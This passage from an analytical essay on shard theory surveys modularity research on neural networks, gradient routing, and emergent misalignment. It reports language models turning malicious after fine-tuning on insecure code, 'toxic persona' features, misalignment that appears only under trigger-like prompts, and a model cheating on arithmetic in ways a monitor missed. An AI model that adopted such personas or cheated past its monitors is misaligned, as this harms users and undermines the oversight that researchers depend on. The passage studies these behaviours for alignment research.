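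Yang and colleagues did not find such groups in every network. When they used tanh as the function that each neuron applies to its input, most neurons contributed to several tasks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that the tanh networks also have modules, but not ones made of groups of neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is J + P and another's is J − P, where J is a signal about juice and P is a signal about people. Removing either neuron disturbs both signals. But the neurons rise and fall together when J changes, and removing that shared direction eliminates J and leaves P intact.

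Saha and colleagues tested this on two tasks that Yang and colleagues had used. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored each division by removing its parts and measuring how much this damaged one task while sparing the other.

| How the parts may be defined | Softplus network | Tanh network |
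|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at other angles too | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network would look like one big circuit if we removed only neurons, even though removing directions separates it into two parts. Failing to find shards among neurons is therefore weak evidence against shards. However, Saha and colleagues chose the two tasks in advance, picked a pair that seemed to need no common computation, and searched for directions that would separate them. Their success shows that the network can be divided this way, but another pair of tasks might have given a division that cut across this one.

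Large language models also show some modularity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks involving language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons most influenced the answer. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks outside it.

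There were also levels within the domains. Arithmetic problems in different formats used many of the same neurons, and mathematics overlapped more with computer code than with physical reasoning. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, they largely recovered the four domains, so the domains are not just categories the researchers imposed.

But the method is likely to miss shared circuitry. It compares two versions of a problem, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and a neuron scores zero if its activity is the same in both. A neuron that every task needs could easily behave like that. So despite the low overlap, the four domains may be distinct branches that depend on a large common part.

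Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found a sharper limit to modularity in smaller models. They measured the average activity of 939,008 neurons in four domains, using three models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one domain. Removing the neurons most selective for a domain did much more damage in that domain than in the others. When the domains were four groups of academic subjects, no neuron passed the 60% threshold, although a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the network's activity more than 85% of the time.

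Armstrong and colleagues suggest that training creates separate parts only when different portions of the data use different words and symbols. Chinese text and Python code have few symbols in common, so they tend to change different weights, whereas biology and physics questions are both in English. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training data. Their results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues. A neuron could be active for every subject but matter to the answer in only one, and Han and colleagues studied much larger models.

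Even the clear boundaries have exceptions. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons, even though the problems were in English. We could say that the code part also does maths, or that code and maths share a part. The result fits the overlap between maths and code in the larger models.

### Skills that contain other skills

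Some skills may be learnable only if they contain simpler ones. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to say whether a different set of four positions held an odd or even number of ones. A composite task was to do the same for all 16 positions together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite one, but none of 40 trained on the composite task alone did.

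The successful networks probably solve the simple tasks first and then combine the results. If so, each simple skill is part of the composite skill and also a complete skill in its own right. Similarly, a shard for grabbing juice might be a subshard of a plan for visiting the fridge and still work by itself whenever juice is within reach.

Michaud and colleagues then trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite one. They tried to delete neurons so that a network kept one composite skill and lost the other. The two skills were often entangled, and a little more training could partly restore the one they had tried to remove. But in some networks, depending on the random starting weights, they could separate the skills cleanly. The same tasks and training method can therefore lead to different structures, so we may have to ask how many shards a particular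 network has rather than how many a task produces.

Michaud and colleagues also cut down a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to specialise in Python code. After some further training, deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. Their method of judging relevance was simple, so a better one might reveal a part of the model specialised for Python. They leave open whether such models contain many circuits for particular tasks or get their abilities from a single unified algorithm.

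The two skull-drawing networks, one from Picbreeder and one trained by gradient descent, suggest that real networks may not fit any of the four structures neatly. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's organisation "fractured", because it uses several disconnected mechanisms where one would do, and "entangled", because mechanisms that ought to be independent interfere with one another. The trained copy doesn't represent the skull's two sides as symmetrical until its final layer, whereas symmetry appears early in the Picbreeder network and persists.

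Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but was wrong all three times when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that it used different procedures for the two questions. It may have, but it may instead have had one adding procedure that worked badly on questions about animals.

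Fracture and entanglement would affect a count of shards differently. If juice-seeking were fractured, the baby might have one mechanism for juice in the kitchen and another for juice in the garden, so what looked like one shard would be two. If these mechanisms were also entangled with toy-seeking, removing either could disturb the baby's play. The network would then not be a single unified circuit, but its parts wouldn't be independent enough to count as separate shards.

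### Boundaries made by training

Researchers can also try to build a network with known parts. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, who include Turner, introduced a way to control which part of a network each piece of training data changes. In its simplest form, the method adds one term to the reinforcement rule:

Δθᵢ = α R mᵢ ∂ log π(a | o) / ∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ is a single weight, and the researcher sets mᵢ to 1 if this event may change the weight and to 0 otherwise. This resembles the imagined network in which rewards for maths changed only one layer, except that the researcher decides which weights each reward may change.

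Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent had a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that determined how much each module contributed. When the researchers could see that the agent had reached the diamond, the training update changed the diamond module but not the ghost module, and vice versa for the ghost. When they couldn't see which it had reached, the update changed both modules. Turning off the ghost module after training steered the agent towards diamonds, even when the researchers had seen the outcomes of only a small fraction of episodes.

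This agent was designed so that history and causal role largely agree, so we can reasonably say it has a diamond-shard and a ghost-shard. Each module also receives the whole scene separately, so each can form its own picture of the grid. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built language models with a large shared core that is always active and small modules for particular subjects. One setting controls how often a subject's data may change the core as well as that subject's module. Raising it makes the model better at the subject but less modular.

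In a test with children's stories, the core alone, with the module for stories about deadlines turned off, predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen those stories matched the ordinary model at 65% of its training. The module seems to hold only what deadline stories require beyond general storytelling, so describing it as everything the model uses to write them would be misleading.

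Other versions of the method have targeted unwanted behaviour and knowledge:

- Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of neurons to a language model that could cheat on arithmetic problems. When a monitor detected cheating, the update changed only one set. Deleting that set almost eliminated cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect. When they left out the routing but still deleted the set, the model cheated about 22% of the time.
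- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, confined biology knowledge to chosen parts of a model trained on Wikipedia. This slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6%.
- *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable sections of a model that already has it. Training on general data with those sections turned off lets the old copies of the knowledge decay elsewhere in the model.

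These methods change the network instead of revealing how it was already divided. They add neurons, slow learning or cause existing knowledge to decay, and the researcher's choices determine where the boundaries go. In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues made half of a small network's internal code represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other half represent 5 to 9. Nothing about the shapes of handwritten digits favours this division, and an ordinary network trained on one group could reproduce the other fairly well. So being able to impose a boundary is not evidence that an ordinary network has it.

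A gentler intervention is to penalize a network's connections during training, which encourages modules without specifying what they should be for. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes policy networks trained this way, which repeatedly developed one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement. These modules resemble the directional channels in the mouse's network more than shards for particular goals. But the penalty helped create them, so a network trained without it might not have them.

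Routing can still provide indirect evidence about natural divisions, because its effects often spread beyond the examples that researchers label. When Cloud and colleagues restricted updates for the word "California" to a single number inside a language model, that number also came to represent Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption, and their explanation is that once a region has learned something useful for related data, training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn it. Shilov and colleagues likewise found that unlabelled examples of the knowledge they wanted to isolate mostly changed the parts of the network they had reserved for it. What a region absorbs depends partly on which things the network represents as similar, and the researchers didn't choose those similarities.

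A follow-up experiment could impose many different boundaries on copies of the same network and measure how much each slows learning or reduces performance. If a few boundaries did almost no harm and the rest did much more, that would suggest that training favours those few. Using routing to separate the mouse's drives towards the cheese and the corner would be harder, since nobody could label its original rewards as being for one or the other.

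## What if the criteria disagree, and which claims need a unique division?

In the agent with a diamond module and a ghost module, reinforcement history and causal role largely agree because Cloud and colleagues designed the training that way. They need not agree in an ordinary language model. The criteria disagree in emergent misalignment, where training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave on many unrelated ones.

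### From insecure code to villainy

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The malicious answers didn't appear when the training code was secure, or insecure but framed as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

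The effect is common but appears in only a minority of a model's answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for models trained on good advice in the same fields.

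In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the model for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. They also produced the effect in o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary items to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour.

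Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 items whose activation had increased most and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the item's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding these directions made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest item responds mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they call it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm. They argue that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during its original training on text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplified them because such characters tend to give bad answers.

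OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation had fallen most. Boosting one of them, which seems to represent the model's usual helpful manner, brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%. But suppressing many of the best features of this kind caused little misbehavior in the original model. OpenAI therefore distinguishes persona features that drive misalignment from assistant features that protect against it.

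### One shard or several?

If we divide shards by reinforcement history, everything that the insecure-code examples strengthened is a single shard, including both the habit of writing insecure code and the villainous answers. A model trained on bad medical advice has a different shard, unless we count all bad answers as similar events. The experiment with educational framing suggests that we shouldn't judge similarity by the answers alone, since training on insecure code had different effects depending on why the user seemed to want it.

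Activating context gives a finer division. Different dictionary items activate for toxic characters, sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction, so there could be three shards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests another division by context. It examines three methods of preventing emergent misalignment, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data. The resulting models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data or, with one method, the instruction used to prevent the misalignment. The misalignment thus seems to have one part that appears in almost any context and another that needs a trigger.

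Dividing shards by causal role gives boundaries that match neither of the other two divisions. Steering with the toxic persona makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but doesn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm items does reduce its accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that later training could separate insecure code from general villainy. They retrained a misaligned model on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. At the end of retraining, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. What looks like one shard by its history therefore has parts that respond differently to the same retraining.

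The features that training changes most also aren't the ones that control behavior most. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by how much its activation increased, and the other nine features that Wang and colleagues kept ranked between 31st and 573rd. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation in any of their four models between how far training shifted a feature and how well it worked for steering. Even two tests of causal role could disagree, since the feature that best induced misalignment in a model was sometimes poor at removing it.

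A shift in a feature's activation is only indirect evidence about its training history, because a small change upstream could greatly increase the activation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Removing a small set of persona directions from a model's activations abolished misalignment, but removing them from the weight gradient during training did not. Fine-tuning may be changing other parts of the network so that they activate an existing persona, in which case the updates needn't point along the persona directions. The persona would then be essential to the shard by causal role, even though the updates didn't build it.

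It is also unclear whether two misaligned models contain the same shard. Earlier research found very similar misalignment directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the direction from a model trained on insecure code doesn't always transfer. Removing that direction from a model trained on medical advice increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

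All of this assumes that training amplifies some persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that harmful training instead damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. If so, looking for the shard that grew would be a mistake, because the main change would be that the personas became less distinct.

### Four positions for a defender

A defender of shards could settle the disagreement by ranking the criteria, but would have to justify the order. Pope and Turner's definition puts history first, which makes insecure coding and villainy subshards of one shard. Turner's 2024 description drops history and emphasises influence on behaviour, so the toxic persona could count as a shard by itself.

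Experiments can help when the criteria disagree. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared several ways of grouping the same subcomponents. On 20 toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping subcomponents that were important at the same times scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping those that affected the output in similar ways scored −0.01.

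Joint importance also did better on the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. When Mayner switched on only the groups it selected for the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", they restored 99.9% of the model's preference for "her". Groups from two gradient-based methods restored almost none of it. But on a set of 27 artificial decompositions, joint importance did no better than chance, while similarity of effect scored 0.36. Putting context before effects is therefore a good rule only for some networks.

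Shard theory would explain little about most of the systems it was meant to describe if all three criteria had to draw the same boundary around a shard. The diamond and ghost modules would probably pass this test, but the personas in GPT-4o would not. Turner's family-shard would also fail, because its parts have different triggers and effects. Nobody seems to require this agreement. Chan, posting as LawrenceC, includes all three features in his description of shards, but a computation can have them without the criteria agreeing on where it ends.

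A third option is to choose the criterion that suits the purpose. The vocabulary of "cognitive patterns" rests on a similar idea, since it is judged by its usefulness. Someone choosing training data for GPT-4o might group computations by history, while someone trying to suppress its villainous answers would group them by causal role. Both could be right, as long as they state the purpose of any shard count they report.

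Kaj Sotala, who has written about the human mind as a collection of subagents, made a similar concession in a comment on Chan's nine theses. Chan had contrasted shards, which may be inactive most of the time, with subagents. Sotala replied that his subagents could be inactive too, but that this "depends on where exactly you'd draw the boundaries for specific subagents". He added that the concept of a subagent doesn't necessarily match natural divisions in reality. His remark is compatible with letting purpose settle the boundaries, though he didn't say that it should.

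The most modest position treats shards only as a useful description. Chan's first thesis is that agents are "well modeled as" being made of shards, and two different divisions can both be good models. Turner's preference for the word "frame" also suggests this position. In the 2026 thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant called shard theory a useful lens for current language models but expected it to stop being useful for more capable systems. A description this flexible might fit any agent, so it is worth using only if it lets us predict something we couldn't predict from a record of the agent's past behaviour.

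A single count of shards in GPT-4o would be hard to defend on this evidence, so the last two positions are the easiest to accept. Their drawback is that some of shard theory's claims depend on there being definite shards.

### Which claims survive a change of division?

A claim doesn't need a unique division if it stays true under every division that fits the same facts. The table sorts the main claims by this test.

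| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Behaviour varies with context | No division |
| A trained agent need not pursue reward itself | No division, if stated as a prediction about behaviour |
| Early training affects how the agent finally behaves | No division |
| Shards care about concepts in the agent's world model | Parts with identifiable inputs, though several divisions might do |
| Active shards bid for plans | Parts that can each influence the planner |
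| Shards form coalitions or bargain | Definite parties, and sometimes a definite number of them |
| Agentic shards gain power | Parts that researchers can recognise before and after training |

We can use the invented cheese agent to test one claim from each end of the table. The agent is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is near, and this is true under all three of the earlier divisions.

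Now suppose that further training lowers the logit advantage of the cheese by 1 at every distance. The agent then goes to the cheese 73%, 27% and 5% of the time, down from 88%, 50% and 12%. One analyst could say that the corner shard has gained power, because its pull has grown from 2 to 3. Another could say that the cheese shard has weakened and the corner shard is unchanged. A third, who sees only one shard, would say that no shard has gained power over another. They agree about the behaviour, so only facts about the network's internals could show which analyst is right.

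Chan describes how an agentic shard, one that pursues a goal strategically across contexts, might gain power. For example, a shard for staying healthy steers someone away from sweet shops, so the sweet-shard is rarely active, gets no reinforcement and slowly loses influence. However we divide the shards, we can check whether the person visits fewer shops and whether the habit of buying sweets fades. The claim that one shard gained power over another depends more on the division, because someone who assigned both tendencies to a single food-shard could say that it had learned to plan ahead. Chan is unsure whether agents become more coherent through a power grab or through shards merging and reconciling.

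Predictions about bargaining are even more sensitive to how we divide an agent into shards. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Lang describes a proposed "values handshake", in which shards agree to divide the future according to their chances of winning a conflict. Suppose an agent has three shards of strength 2, for juice, milk and toys. If each has an equal chance, juice and milk together get two-thirds of the future. If we count them as one drinks shard and still give each shard an equal chance, drinks get half. If chances are proportional to strength, drinks get two-thirds either way. But if the strongest shard always wins, a combined drinks shard of strength 4 gets everything. The prediction stays the same however we divide the shards only if a group's chance of winning always equals the sum of its members' chances.

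Claims about persistence face a different difficulty, which shows up in the full version of the equation that Soubki and colleagues use for traits:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The second term, which they call transmission, is the average change in the scores themselves, weighted by the new probabilities of the responses. It is zero for a trait visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Training can change how the network represents an internal trait, so the term can be nonzero in that case.

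Suppose a trait has an average strength of 0.8 along some direction in a model's activations, and training rotates that direction by 60 degrees but changes nothing else. A researcher who keeps measuring along the old direction gets 0.4, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and reports that the trait has halved, while one who finds the new direction reports no change. Soubki and colleagues kept their measurements comparable in their experiment on internal traits by training only the layers after the one they measured. Ordinary training can also change the measured layer and those before it, so measurements of a shard may not be comparable.

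### Do training updates match the finished parts?

The suggestion by Bushnaq and colleagues to express training updates in terms of a network's subcomponents could bring history and the finished network together. Each update would take the form

Δθ = Σ a_c P_c + r

Here P_c is a subcomponent, a_c is the amount by which the update strengthens or weakens it, and r is the part of the update that the subcomponents can't account for. The remainder matters because an update may create a new subcomponent or alter an existing one, for example by changing the direction it writes to.

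Suppose an analysis of a trained network groups the subcomponents for grabbing and crying into a juice-shard, and those for greeting and waving into a shard for interacting with adults. Rewards for juice and for a parent's smile could change these four subcomponents in several ways.

| Result | Juice rewards: grab, cry, greet, wave | Smile rewards: grab, cry, greet, wave |
|---|---|---|
| History matches the groups | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 3 |
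| History cuts across the groups | 3, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 3 |
| Everything changes together | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

A match would be good evidence for a privileged division, especially if it recurred with subcomponents from different random seeds. If the division by history cut across the groups, both divisions might be real, and a speaker would have to say which they meant. If everything changed together, the rewards would not be evidence for the boundary between the two shards.

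Some agreement would come for free, however. For one input x, the gradient for a weight matrix has the form g xᵀ, where g describes how the loss depends on the matrix's output. Its overlap with a subcomponent that reads along v and writes along u is

(g · u)(x · v)

If the input has no component along v, the overlap is zero and a reward can't directly strengthen the subcomponent. The history and activating-context criteria are therefore bound to agree to some extent. Agreement with the results of removing parts would be more informative.

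The remainder could also be very large. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues has 9,972 live subcomponents for about 28 million weights, so they span at most 0.04% of the possible directions of change. An update in a random direction would have about that share of its squared length inside the span. A real update might have far more, but length is probably the wrong measure. It would be better to apply only the part of the update that the subcomponents account for and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it did in training. If it didn't, the subcomponents of the trained network would be poorly suited to describing how it learned.

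Nobody appears to have published this test. Bushnaq and colleagues list it as future work, along with decomposing the total weight change from fine-tuning. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues still described a similar comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning as a potential application of their method.

The nearest experiments start from the updates instead. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) splits the recorded weight changes between checkpoints into components along perpendicular directions, and these components sum exactly to each change. But the directions depend on the parameterization and the checkpoint frequency, and they needn't correspond to parts of the finished network.

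*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) comes closer to comparing history with causal role. Rosser computed a gradient for each of 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a 4-billion-weight model, then learned a dictionary of 500 "atoms", directions that many of the gradients share. Changing the weights along one atom could raise the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, yet the gradients behind that atom were only weakly alike, with an average cosine of 0.10. The gradients behind an atom linked to yes-or-no answers were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.65. Changing the weights along that atom raised the share of such answers from 39% to 51% at most, though it could also eliminate them.

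Rosser points out that an atom's effect also depends on how often the model already shows the behavior, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two criteria. The atoms also don't settle how fine the division should be, since grammar correction appears in three of them and code generation in five.
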